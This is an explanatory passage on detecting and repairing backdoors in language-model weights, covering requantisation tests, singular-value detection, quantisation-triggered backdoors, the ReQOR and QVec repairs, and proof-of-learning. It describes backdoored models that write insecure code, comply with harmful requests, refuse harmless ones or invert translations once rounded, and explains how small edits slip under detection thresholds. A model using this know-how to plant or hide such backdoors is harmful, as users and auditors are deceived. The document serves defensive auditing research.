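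Mishra and Mehreen made a similar comparison on a real model while studying unlearning, which means editing a model to make it forget particular material. They edited Llama 2 7B to forget a set of news articles, which changed its weights by 0.00003 on average and left 83% of them unchanged. They then quantised the original and edited models and counted how many weights had the same quantised value in both.

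| Precision | Same value, one grid for the whole model | Same value, one grid per matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 99.19% | 99.00% |
| 4-bit | 100.00% | 99.94% |

In a model with seven billion weights, an overlap of 99.94% leaves about four million mismatches, so a requantisation test would reveal the edit at once. The grids in this experiment were also unusually coarse. The 4-bit step was 0.268 when the whole model shared one grid, more than 30 times the step in the imaginary matrix. Quantisers that use small groups have finer grids, so the same edit would produce more mismatches.

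The rounded overlap of 100.00% shows that a coarse enough grid can erase nearly all of a small edit. This doesn't weaken the test, because if every code and scale matches, the suspect is identical to the model the auditor just made from the clean original, and any edit someone made along the way is gone. The suspect still contains whatever survived from the original, which may include a backdoor designed to appear on rounding.

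Rounding can undo the effect of an edit as well as hide it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models edited to forget material behaved much the same at 8 bits as at full precision, but tended to recover that material at 4 bits. Abitante and colleagues explain that full fine-tuning for unlearning makes many tiny changes, most of which don't cross a rounding midpoint. LoRA tolerates much larger training steps and concentrates the change in fewer directions, and their LoRA edits survived 4-bit rounding better. Likewise, a backdoor planted before rounding can survive only if it changes the stored values, which the test compares.

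### Finding a concentrated edit among rounding errors

The singular values of the weight difference ΔW can sometimes reveal an edit even when the auditor can't repeat the rounding. Rounding errors are spread across all directions, while a LoRA-style edit may be concentrated in one or a few, so it can produce an unusually large singular value even if its total size is far smaller than that of the errors.

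Random-matrix theory gives a threshold for this. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, study a large matrix of random noise to which someone has added a few fixed directions, sometimes called a spiked matrix. Take a square matrix with *n* rows whose noise entries have spread τ, and add a single direction of strength θ, which is the edit's only non-zero singular value. For normally distributed noise, their result becomes:

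- The largest singular value of the noise alone is about 2τ√n.
- If θ is below τ√n, the edit doesn't move the largest singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors contain no information about its direction.
- If θ is above τ√n, a separate singular value appears at θ + τ²n/θ.

The hypothetical matrix has a norm of 0.02 × 4,096, or about 82, so an edit in a single direction that is 0.1% of that norm has a strength of 0.082. The threshold is the square root of 4,096, or 64, times the spread of the noise.

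| Comparison | Noise spread | Threshold | Largest singular value from noise | Singular value from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit suspect and unrounded original | 0.0023 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Hidden |
| 8-bit suspect and unrounded original | 0.00017 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.083 |
| 4-bit suspect and requantised original | 0.00036 | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.088 |

At 8 bits the edit is easy to see without requantising the original. At 4 bits it disappears unless the auditor compares the suspect with a requantised original. That comparison is still noisy, because a few weights jump by a full quantisation step while their neighbours don't move. But the jumps are more frequent where the edit is larger, and they go in the direction of the edit, so on average they reproduce it. Their spread is roughly the square root of the product of the step and the average change, √(0.0081 × 0.000016) ≈ 0.00036. The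 exact figure depends on how evenly the edit covers the matrix.

The threshold for comparing a 4-bit suspect with the unrounded original is a strength of 0.15, or 0.18% of the matrix's norm. The analysis can find a one-direction edit about 64 times smaller than the rounding error. An edit spread over hundreds of directions would have to be much larger in total for the analysis to find it.

An edit below the threshold can still work as a backdoor. If an input of length 1 matches the edit's input direction exactly, the edit moves the output by 0.082 in one direction, while the rounding error moves it by only about 0.0023 in that direction. The rest of the error is spread over the other 4,095 directions. The auditor has to search all 4,096 because, unlike the intruder, they don't know which one matters.

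The thresholds are approximate because rounding errors don't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. The simple formula assumes that the noise entries are independent and have the same spread, and that the edit has only a few directions, chosen independently of the noise. The weights determine the rounding errors, so the errors are not random. With a fine grid and irregular weights they behave much like independent noise, but groups with different scales have errors of different sizes, and real matrices contain outliers. Someone who knows the grid can also choose an edit to suit the errors. It is safer for an auditor to quantise several clean matrices from the same model and measure the usual size of the errors' singular values than to rely on the formula alone.

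### Quantisers that depend on sample data

Plain rounding needs only the weights. Several popular quantisers also run the model on sample text, called calibration data, to find out which weights matter most. An auditor without the same calibration data can't expect to reproduce the same file.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the errors so far. A weight may have changed before it is rounded, so its final value can be more than half a step from the original. A model that has only been quantised with GPTQ can therefore fail the check on error size. GPTQ also makes the errors depend on one another, which violates the independence assumption behind the singular-value threshold.

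AWQ measures the average magnitude of each input to a matrix and rescales the corresponding weights before rounding, with a compensating change elsewhere. The model computes nearly the same function, but its stored weights are on a different scale from the original's. Yu and colleagues left the weight-difference measurements blank for AWQ for this reason. An auditor who subtracts the original weights directly will find large differences throughout an AWQ model, even one that nobody has tampered with. The auditor may be able to estimate the scaling factors and divide them out first.

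The calibration data is normally the only source of randomness in quantisation. *REAL-Q* (2026) reports that its own method and all those it was compared with give the same result every time if the calibration set is fixed. Methods that use no data don't have even that source of randomness, as *Rethinking Post-Training Quantization* (2025) notes about its own method. The same paper calibrated SpQR, which does use data, with 128 randomly drawn text samples. Someone who knows only which collections the samples came from can't tell which 128 to use.

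Different calibration samples can noticeably change the finished model. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026), four random draws from the same text collection gave 2-bit versions of Mistral-7B with average accuracies between 42.5% and 45.0% on ten tasks. At 4 bits the effect can be small, as in *REAL-Q*, where five random draws produced nearly identical scores on a small Qwen model. The choice of text also matters more for some methods than for others. In *AWQ* (2023), calibrating on one kind of text and testing on another hurt GPTQ several times as much as AWQ.

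All of these experiments measured model quality, not how many stored values changed. Two models with almost the same score can still differ in millions of stored values, so similar quality doesn't mean a requantisation test would pass. An auditor without the calibration data can quantise the original several times with different samples and check whether the suspect differs from these versions more than they differ from one another. This would probably expose a large edit, but a small one could fall within the normal variation.

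### Missing settings and inexact software

Even without calibration data, the declared method may be too vague to repeat. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a label such as INT4, meaning 4-bit integers, doesn't identify a particular quantised model. Reproducing one also requires details such as the exact checkpoint, the method, the group size, any calibration data, which layers the quantiser skipped, the software version and the hardware.

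The best evidence on how often people can repeat a quantisation comes from *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026). It examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in August 2026 for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. Of these repositories, 198 contained model weights, but none recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantisation with certainty. The full-precision weights and any calibration input were available for up to 148 of them, but none stated how the quantising program had been compiled, and only 19 gave its version.

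Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one. They could not reproduce the other seven, partly because two details were missing.

The quantisation format can vary between matrices in the same model. The label Q4_K_M suggests a 4-bit model, but in one file with that label the publisher had kept some matrices at 32 bits and stored others at 5, 6 or 8 bits. The header of a GGUF file lists the formats of all its matrices, so an auditor can check them in the suspect file itself.

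The files also depended on a compiler setting that controls whether the processor multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single operation. Processors that can do this round once instead of twice, which can change the last digit of the result. GGUF's more elaborate formats search for the scale that gives each block of weights the smallest error, and a difference in the last digit can lead the search to a different scale. With the right recipe and compiler setting, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp, and none of the six builds tried reproduced it.

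Many GGUF files also depend on an importance matrix, a set of statistics from calibration text that the quantiser uses to select which weights to protect. When Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one from the same text and model, all 186 entries differed from the publisher's, typically by about 0.005%. Using their version instead of the publisher's changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tensors. An auditor therefore needs the publisher's matrix file, not just the calibration text.

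Quantisation can be repeatable despite these failures. Liu and Tsai ran each of 16 combinations of machine, program build and format ten times, and each combination produced an identical file every time. The differences came from changing the machine or the build. Liu and Tsai did not test GPTQ or AWQ, which run on graphics processors and may be harder to reproduce.

Differences between untampered builds can look like tampering. In one 4-bit Qwen model, two untampered builds disagreed on 0.22% of the weights, about the same share that the 0.1% edit moved in the imaginary matrix. Counting the mismatches can't distinguish these cases, but measuring their size can. The differences between the Qwen builds were mostly slight changes of scale, which moved a typical affected weight by 1.4% of the spread of the weights, whereas changing a stored code by one step moved a weight by about 27% of the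 spread.

Liu and Tsai used this gap to build a statistical check that counts only the larger changes. When the two builds differed only in the compiler setting and the auditor knew the software version, the check reliably detected random tampering with as few as 0.02% of the weights. An auditor who has to allow for many possible builds must tolerate more variation, and about two million one-step changes could then go unnoticed in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

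A deliberate edit can do better than random changes. Liu and Tsai made a targeted edit small enough to pass all their statistical checks, and it still changed the model's next word on two of three test prompts. They concluded that only an exact match is a reliable defence. They also made exact matches much easier to get by turning off the combined multiply-and-add operation when compiling the quantiser. All four formats they tested then came out identical on two types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, llama.cpp did not turn this operation off by default.

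A maker who only quantised the model can support that claim by publishing the missing details: the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the software version and build settings, and the calibration file. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes one such record, which stores the random seed used to select the calibration samples and digital fingerprints of the resulting files. If the maker won't provide these details, the auditor can't confirm the claim, but missing records aren't evidence of tampering, because almost nobody keeps them.

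### Quantising the original yourself

Most people who download a quantised model need a small model that they can trust as much as the original, not proof that a stranger quantised it honestly. The simplest way to get such a model is to download the publisher's full-precision weights, check them as described earlier, and quantise them on a trusted machine. The publisher's own quantised version, if there is one, is just as good, provided that its hash or signature checks out.

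Requantising the model usually takes little computing power. llama.cpp quantises on an ordinary processor, and Liu and Tsai did all their work on one Apple computer and one PC, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Methods that use calibration data need more computing power, but not much data. *AWQ* reports good results with 16 text sequences, about a tenth of what GPTQ required. The user also chooses the calibration text, which matters because a matching requantisation shows only that the maker used a particular calibration file, not that the file was harmless.

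The approach doesn't work if the quantised file is the only version available. Many popular quantised models are also fine-tunes, and the right source for those is the full-precision fine-tune, not the base model. Quantising the base model would produce a clean file, but without the features people wanted. Requantising the fine-tune can show that the quantised file differs from it only by quantisation, but the auditor still has to explain how the fine-tune differs from its base.

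## When honest rounding switches the backdoor on

A quantised file can pass the requantisation test and still contain a backdoor. Suppose a maker publishes a fine-tuned model at full precision, along with a 4-bit copy. The full-precision model behaves well in every test. An auditor quantises it by the declared method, and every code and scale matches the maker's 4-bit file. The two files differ only by rounding, as the maker claimed, but the 4-bit copy writes insecure code when the full-precision model doesn't.

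*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can prepare a language model that behaves well until a user quantises it. One of the paper's coding models, a tampered StarCoder-3B, wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and 2.8% at 8 bits. The untampered original's code was secure 70.5% of the time, so the tampered model looked like an improvement at full precision. The 8-bit copy still did nearly as well as the original on programming tests. By 2026, *Widening the Gap* had extended the finding to more sophisticated quantisers, including GPTQ, AWQ and some GGUF formats, on which earlier attacks had failed.

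Testing the full-precision model can't rule out a backdoor that rounding switches on. Many different full-precision models round to the same copy, and Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that these models can behave differently.

### What comparing the weights can still show

The requantisation test passed in this example because the auditor rounded the maker's own file. It would fail if the auditor rounded an independent clean original instead. If the clean original behaves well after the same rounding and the suspect doesn't, some of the codes or scales in the two rounded files must differ. The auditor can also subtract the clean original from the suspect at full precision, which keeps rounding error out of the comparison. A difference in either comparison disproves a claim that the maker only quantised the original. If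 the maker openly fine-tuned the model, though, both comparisons will show differences whether or not there is a backdoor.

Comparing summary statistics is no substitute for subtracting the weights entry by entry. The backdoored models Liu and Yan (2026) examined in *AGENTQ* had weight statistics that matched the clean base to three or four significant figures. They also served one model file at two precisions. It behaved normally at 16 bits but misbehaved when the software rounded it to 4 bits on loading. A matching file hash therefore doesn't show which behaviour a user will get.

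The fault can also lie outside the base model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, studied LoRA corrections that a third party distributes as separate files. The owner quantises a genuine base model with ordinary tools, then adds one of these corrections. The requantisation test passes even against the true original, because nobody altered the base.

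One of these corrections, for content moderation, marked 7.33% of the prohibited requests in a chosen category as safe with a full-precision base and 70.67% with a 4-bit base. For a harmless correction for the same task, the rate went from 7.33% to 7.67%. The malicious correction's weight statistics stayed close to the harmless one's, so the change in behaviour was much better evidence than the weights.

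### Using the full-precision model as a guide for repair

When a backdoor is dormant at full precision, the defender already has a well-behaved version of the same model. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) uses that version to repair the rounded one, without needing a clean original, examples of the bad behaviour or further training.

It starts by running the quantised model on 50 harmless prompts. At each matrix, the defender takes the input *x* that arrives there and calculates how much rounding changes the output:

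c(x) = (W_full − W_rounded) · x

Using the same input for both versions isolates that one matrix's error from errors carried over from earlier layers. The defender collects these output differences and finds their strongest directions by singular value decomposition. The repair then adds back the part of c(x) that lies in those directions, so the rounded matrix's output matches the full-precision result in those directions and is unchanged in the others. Like a LoRA correction, the repair consists of two thin matrices for each original matrix.

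Seo and colleagues tested the method on four language models, three published attacks and three behaviours: inserting a brand name into answers, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. The table shows results for the attack with the highest success rates, using 32 directions per matrix. Success rates are averages over one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the MMLU scores are averages over all three attacks.

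| Model | Inserts brand name | Refuses harmless requests | Complies with harmful requests | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.4% → 0% | 33.6% → 5.6% | 88.2% → 2.4% | +1.7 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99.3% → 0% | 100% → 0.2% | 91.7% → 0% | +0.6 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.9% → 0% | 95.1% → 0% | 91.1% → 3.3% | +2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.4% → 0% | 39.6% → 11.8% | 89.6% → 3.6% | +0.5 points |

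MMLU scores rose, presumably because the repair also corrects some ordinary rounding error. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fell by up to 1.8 points on two models and rose on the other two. The repair worked least well on the smallest model, which still refused 11.8% of harmless requests, compared with 0.9% at full precision.

Restoring every direction the prompts revealed worked slightly better in most tests, but it increased the average model size from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB. That is about the size of the same models at 16 bits, so an owner with that much memory could skip quantisation. The 32-direction version takes 2.90 GiB. The extra directions matter more against a newer type of attack, which succeeded 68.2% of the time without a defence. The 32-direction version reduced this to 6.9%, and the full version reduced it to 0.3%.

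The experiments also show that the largest part of a weight difference may not be the part that most affects behaviour. In three of the test settings, Seo and colleagues repaired only one direction per matrix. When they chose that direction from the output differences, the attack success rate fell to zero. When they used the strongest direction of the raw weight difference instead, the rate averaged 30%, compared with about 61% without a repair.

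The method can only restore what the full-precision model does. In one configuration, the supposedly benign Gemma model already complied with 66.7% of harmful requests at full precision, and Seo and colleagues left it out of their averages. They also didn't test the method against attackers who know about it and design a backdoor that barely affects the outputs on harmless prompts.

### Subtracting the rounding change

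In June 2026, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, proposed a simpler repair called QVec. It borrows from task arithmetic, in which researchers treat the weight difference between a base model and a fine-tune as a "task vector". Adding the vector to a model tends to add the behaviour that the fine-tune learned, and subtracting it tends to remove that behaviour. Yang and colleagues treat the change caused by rounding as a task vector for the malicious behaviour. They subtract a fraction α of it from the full-precision weights and then quantise the result:

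W_new = W_full − α · (W_rounded − W_full)

With a step of 0.008 and α = 0.3, a weight of 0.0203 first rounds up to 0.024, a change of 0.0037. Subtracting 30% of that change from the weight gives 0.0192, which rounds down to 0.016. A weight of 0.0213 moves to 0.0205 and still rounds to 0.024. The method therefore changes the codes of only the weights that rounding moved furthest, which now round to the grid point on their other side. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points and the scales stay fixed, about 23% of the codes change.

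The results below cover two small models, Gemma-2B and the coding model StarCoder-1B. NF4 and FP4 are 4-bit formats, and HumanEval is a programming test.

| Model and behaviour | Format | Rate before → after | Benchmark before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B inserts a keyword | 8-bit | 92.9% → 0.07% | MMLU 39.3 → 38.2 |
| Gemma-2B inserts a keyword | NF4 | 89.3% → 0.07% | MMLU 38.9 → 31.9 |
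| Gemma-2B refuses harmless requests | 8-bit | 25.9% → 3.4% | MMLU 39.1 → 36.1 |
| Gemma-2B refuses harmless requests | FP4 | 60.7% → 10.3% | MMLU 33.3 → 30.1 |
| StarCoder-1B writes insecure code | 8-bit | 97.3% → 23% | HumanEval 13.7 → 11.3 |
| StarCoder-1B writes insecure code | NF4 | 95.3% → 11.2% | HumanEval 13.9 → 10.6 |

The method removes most of the bad behaviour, but sometimes reduces accuracy substantially. A fall of seven MMLU points is serious for a model that scored 38.9, since random guessing scores about 25. Yang and colleagues also choose α in a way that a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't copy. They try several values, discard those that hurt accuracy too much and choose the one with the lowest attack success rate, which such a defender can't measure.

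When Seo and colleagues fixed α at 0.3 for all their models, QVec reduced the success rates of the three older attacks to about 6% or less, but MMLU scores fell by 4.9 to 11.4 points. It reduced the newer attack's success rate only from 68.2% to 65.6%. On this evidence ReQOR is the better repair, although the comparison comes from its developers.

Both methods repair a model rather than detect a backdoor, and a successful repair doesn't show that the model had one. They are mainly useful to someone who needs a particular fine-tune, since anyone satisfied with the base model can quantise a clean copy of it instead.

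### Detectors can fail after rounding

Rounding can also make ordinary backdoors, which work at any precision, harder to detect. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted one in two image classifiers, one for everyday objects and animals and the other for traffic signs. A small white square in the corner of a picture made the classifier choose a fixed answer. They ran five published detection methods on each classifier. The detection rate fell from 20% at full precision to 0% at 8 bits, while the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

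These percentages come from very few tests. Each of the five methods was tried once on each of the two classifiers, so 20% means two detections in ten tests. Neural Cleanse made both detections, and the other four methods found nothing at any precision. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier but missed it in the other classifier, whose ordinary accuracy had dropped from 90.8% to 52.7%.

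For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest alteration that makes the classifier give that answer for every picture. An unusually small alteration suggests a backdoor. In the full-precision object classifier, the alteration for the backdoor's answer measured 215.6, against a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, the alteration for every answer measured 27.9. Pandey and Ye attribute this to rounding, which creates flat regions and jumps that mislead the search. The identical sizes suggest that the search broke down, not that the backdoor became better hidden.

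These figures can't be used to predict how detectors for language models will perform. Neural Cleanse can try every answer in turn because these classifiers have only 10 or 43 of them, whereas a language model can produce any text. Pandey and Ye also tested only one network design and one simple trigger. Their results show that a detector that works at full precision can fail on a rounded model, which is a good reason to check language-model detectors at both precisions.

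Evidence from models closer to language models suggests that ordinary backdoors can survive rounding. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found that quantising models that process both images and text either left the backdoor working or ruined the models' normal answers.

Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantisation, which makes sense for ordinary backdoors. But a detector that looks for bad behaviour at full precision will miss a backdoor that only rounding activates, so the quantised model needs its own tests.

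### Testing the model that will run

The practical rule is to test the file that will be deployed, at the precision it will run at. Dardini and colleagues report that doing so would have exposed the bad behaviour in all their experiments. They used models with about a billion parameters and ran each test once.

Running the same inputs through the full-precision model as well makes the result easier to interpret, because it shows which errors appeared with rounding. Li and colleagues propose a paired audit of this kind. The auditor prepares inputs with known correct answers, sorts them into groups and runs each one at both precisions with the same prompt and no randomness in the output. For each group, the auditor calculates:

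harmful change rate = inputs answered correctly at full precision but wrongly after rounding ÷ all inputs in the group

The model fails if the harmful change rate in any group exceeds a limit the auditor set in advance. The auditor counts by group because overall accuracy can hide a targeted change. Suppose a moderation model receives 100 requests in each of ten categories, and rounding causes 60 new mistakes in one category but corrects 40 in the others. Overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but the harmful change rate in the affected category is 60%.

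Quantisation formats with the same number of bits can activate a backdoor to different degrees. Dardini and colleagues studied a translation model built to swap friend and foe in military messages when quantised to 8 bits. It inverted 84% of these terms at 8 bits, 46% in the 4-bit format NF4 and 5% in two other 4-bit formats. An auditor who had tested one of those two formats could have approved a model that was dangerous in NF4. The auditor therefore has to test with the same quantisation format, software and loading settings as the deployment, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

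A paired audit can still miss a backdoor if it doesn't test the kind of input the attacker chose. The models Liu and Yan studied misbehaved only when their weights had been rounded and the prompt contained a trigger. In their tool-selection tests, the quantised models never made the planted choice without the trigger, so running ordinary requests at both precisions would not have revealed the backdoor. Liu and Yan recommend combining the comparison with a search for triggers.

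## Testing the claim that the difference is an improvement

A maker who can't attribute a difference to rounding can still claim that it improves the model. The change might come from fine-tuning for quality, merging several models, pruning (deleting weights to save memory and time), or removing the model's tendency to refuse requests. There is no test for fine-tuning as simple as the requantisation test, but an auditor can still check whether the difference looks like the declared kind of edit, whether it is unusual compared with harmless fine-tunes of the same base model, and what evidence the maker has about the training.

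### The traces of ordinary edits

| Declared edit | Usual trace in ΔW | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Most stored values change, in every layer | Little without a rerun |
| Reinforcement learning | Many values stay the same, but nearly every matrix changes | Little without a rerun |
| LoRA | Low rank in the chosen matrices, zero elsewhere | The rank and the list of matrices |
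| Merging | A weighted sum of other models' differences | The whole sum |
| Simple pruning | Deleted weights become zero and the rest stay the same | Every entry |
| Refusal removal | One direction, the same in every edited matrix | The whole edit, given the direction |

Merging, simple pruning and refusal removal are fixed calculations, so an auditor who knows the details can repeat them. In a common form of merging, the maker adds scaled copies of other models' differences to a shared base:

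W = W_base + a·ΔW_A + b·ΔW_B

If the maker names the ingredients and gives *a* and *b*, the auditor can compute the same sum, and anything left over beyond rounding error is undeclared. If the maker has lost the two numbers, the auditor can estimate them by projecting the suspect's difference onto each ingredient's difference. This is easiest when the ingredients' differences are nearly orthogonal, as *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found them to be in every layer of two models trained with reinforcement learning. The auditor also has to examine the ingredients themselves, because a correct merge can include a backdoored model.

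Pruning can produce a large difference that is easy to verify. Deleting the smaller half, by magnitude, of a set of normally distributed weights gives a difference with a relative norm of about 27%, more than twice that of 4-bit rounding in the earlier example. Every weight in the suspect model should be either zero or exactly its original value, unless the model was retrained after pruning.

Training leaves much less to check, because supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, changes most of the stored weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights were unchanged in three models trained this way.

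Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, changes relatively few of the model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after this stage and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had stayed the same. The changes were spread over nearly all the matrices. In the four models whose rank was measured, ΔW averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, whereas a LoRA edit produces a low-rank ΔW.

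Mukherjee and colleagues ignored weight differences of up to 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues consider a fixed cut-off unreliable, because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. With a test equivalent to exact equality, they found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in 12 models.

Number precision explains much of the pattern. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a signal to change at each training step, yet about 99% look the same afterwards. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16 to run the model. A change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight tends to disappear in the rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that limit is about 0.00008, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is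 about 0.000003, or 26 times smaller. The 32-bit copy accumulates these steps, so they eventually show after rounding unless they cancel each other out.

Supervised fine-tuning typically takes larger steps, so more of its changes survive rounding. When Zhu and colleagues enlarged the steps in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared from its changes too. They argue that precision is only part of the cause, because five runs from the same base model changed overlapping sets of weights despite using different data and algorithms.

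These patterns can be evidence against a maker's claim. BadSeek differs from its original in only one layer, which would be odd for a model that had supposedly gone through ordinary reinforcement learning. The Phi-2 copy that Tanveer edited differs in 0.0002% of its entries, whereas even the sparsest model in Mukherjee and colleagues' survey differs in 4%. Finer details, such as which layers change, are less reliable evidence. *Sparsity Curse* reports that reinforcement learning mostly changes the middle layers, but Mukherjee and colleagues found a fairly even spread.

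A weight difference that matches the claimed improvement is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted the same backdoor with LoRA and, separately, with full fine-tuning, and each version had the kind of difference that its training method normally produces.

### Clean controls

An auditor needs to know what ordinary differences look like before calling one unusual. A clean control is a harmless fine-tune of the same base model, made by the auditor or someone the auditor trusts.

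Khilar measured how strongly a fine-tune's ΔW acts on each token in the vocabulary, expecting a trigger to stand out. But the token scores for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the score reflected the base model rather than what either fine-tune had learned.

Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the scores of the same token in clean models:

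z = (score in the suspect − average clean score) ÷ standard deviation of the clean scores

Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect, and its clean scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 2, so its *z* is 0.5. "Ledger" scores only 3, but its clean scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its *z* is 8. "Ledger" therefore ranks far ahead of "the" once the scores are standardised, despite its lower raw score. In the three trigger designs on which Khilar tried both methods, only the standardised scores identified the trigger, and they did so every time.

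The controls don't have to be trained for the suspect's task, but their training recipe matters. Khilar's test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual step size. Rescaling every model's difference to a typical clean size removed both false alarms.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used stricter controls. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. These controls ruled out two apparent detections. In one, the weight difference of a model that complied with harmful requests pointed to words such as "sorry" and "illegal". For the LoRA version, these words ranked just as high in the control, which had learned to refuse with or without the trigger. The words were therefore evidence that the training had involved refusals, not that a trigger switched them off.

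In the other case, a method for finding triggers ranked the right words at or near the top for three of the backdoors, but it also ranked them high in the controls. The fine-tuned models had learned to recognise those words whether or not the words triggered any behaviour.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't build controls like these. But if the maker supplies the training data, the auditor can train a control on it, which gives a much closer comparison than a generic fine-tune. Even with matched controls, a model honestly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably look much like one with a backdoor that brings up whales.

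### Descriptions, data and recipes

A maker's description of what they did is the weakest evidence they can offer. It takes almost no effort to write and proves nothing by itself, but an auditor can test what it implies. For example, if the maker reports using "LoRA of rank 16 on the attention matrices", ΔW should have at most 16 strong directions in each of those matrices and be zero everywhere else.

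*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a fuller declaration should contain: the versions of the data, code and software, the training settings and random seeds, the hardware, and a hash of the training log. A signature can link the declaration to the model's file, but it can't show that the declaration is true.

The training data and the complete training recipe are stronger evidence. An auditor can search the data for odd phrases paired with odd answers, and can try to repeat the training. The maker may find it hard to share the data if it is private or licensed. A search can miss a trigger that is an ordinary topic rather than a strange phrase. A maker could also train on poisoned data and publish a clean version, so the auditor still needs evidence that the published data is what the model was trained on.

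### Checkpoints and reruns

Repeating the training usually won't provide that tie, because the same recipe can give different weights. Runs that start from different random weights end with different weights. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it starts from a known base, and recorded seeds can fix the order of the data and other random choices, but differences between processors can still change the result.

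Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, and each training step builds on the discrepancies from the previous one.

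Exact reruns are possible with extra work. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh obtained identical results on three types of NVIDIA processor, both when training from scratch and when fine-tuning. They calculated at higher precision than necessary, rounded the intermediate results, and shared a record of rounding decisions between the machines. Their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Without such measures, a rerun can only come close to the suspect's weights, and a small deliberate edit could go unnoticed among the remaining differences.

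Intermediate checkpoints let a verifier rerun short stretches of training, over which discrepancies have little time to grow. Researchers call this approach proof-of-learning. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, divide a run into segments and rerun *k* of them, chosen at random. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

Twenty checks have an 88% chance of catching a run that is 10% fabricated, but only a 2% chance of catching one that is 0.1% fabricated. The second figure is worrying because planting a backdoor can take very little training. BadSeek needed fewer than 100 examples. For a short fine-tune, rerunning every segment is safer.

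Nguyen and colleagues cite later work in which attackers forged passing proof-of-learning records with less work than honest training takes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) responds by requiring makers to commit to the data and the course of training in advance. In SciCheck, makers publish a hash of each batch of checkpoints before they learn which segments the verifier will choose. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model once, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model, and it rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. The test models had at most 500,000 parameters.

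Third parties can also rerun training to look for backdoors directly. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) consider a client who rents computing power from several cloud providers. The client sends some stretches of training to more than one provider and compares the models they return. Honest providers return slightly different models, but a provider that is also teaching the model a backdoor returns one that is further from the rest. In one test, half the providers each planted a different backdoor, and the method identified 99.6% of the malicious providers.

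This method doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it needs as few as three providers, but the client pays again for each repeated stretch of training. The comparison only works if the providers don't collude, and it can't detect poison in the client's own data, since every provider's model would learn the same thing from it. An auditor who arrives after training would need the maker's checkpoints to do anything similar.

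### Attested and proved training

A maker can avoid most of the rerunning by recording the training as it happens. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside training and keeps a signed record of every update. Each entry contains a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the model before and after the update. The program replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that they followed the declared procedure. Replay alone would have only a 1% chance of catching a single undeclared update, but about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 such updates.

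The finished model must also match a fingerprint in the record. Liu and Sharma prove that an edit confined to a few weights will almost certainly change the fingerprint, so someone who altered a handful of neurons after training would be caught. They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The guarantee depends on the engineering assumption that a maker can't tamper with a disguised checking program running on the maker's own computers.

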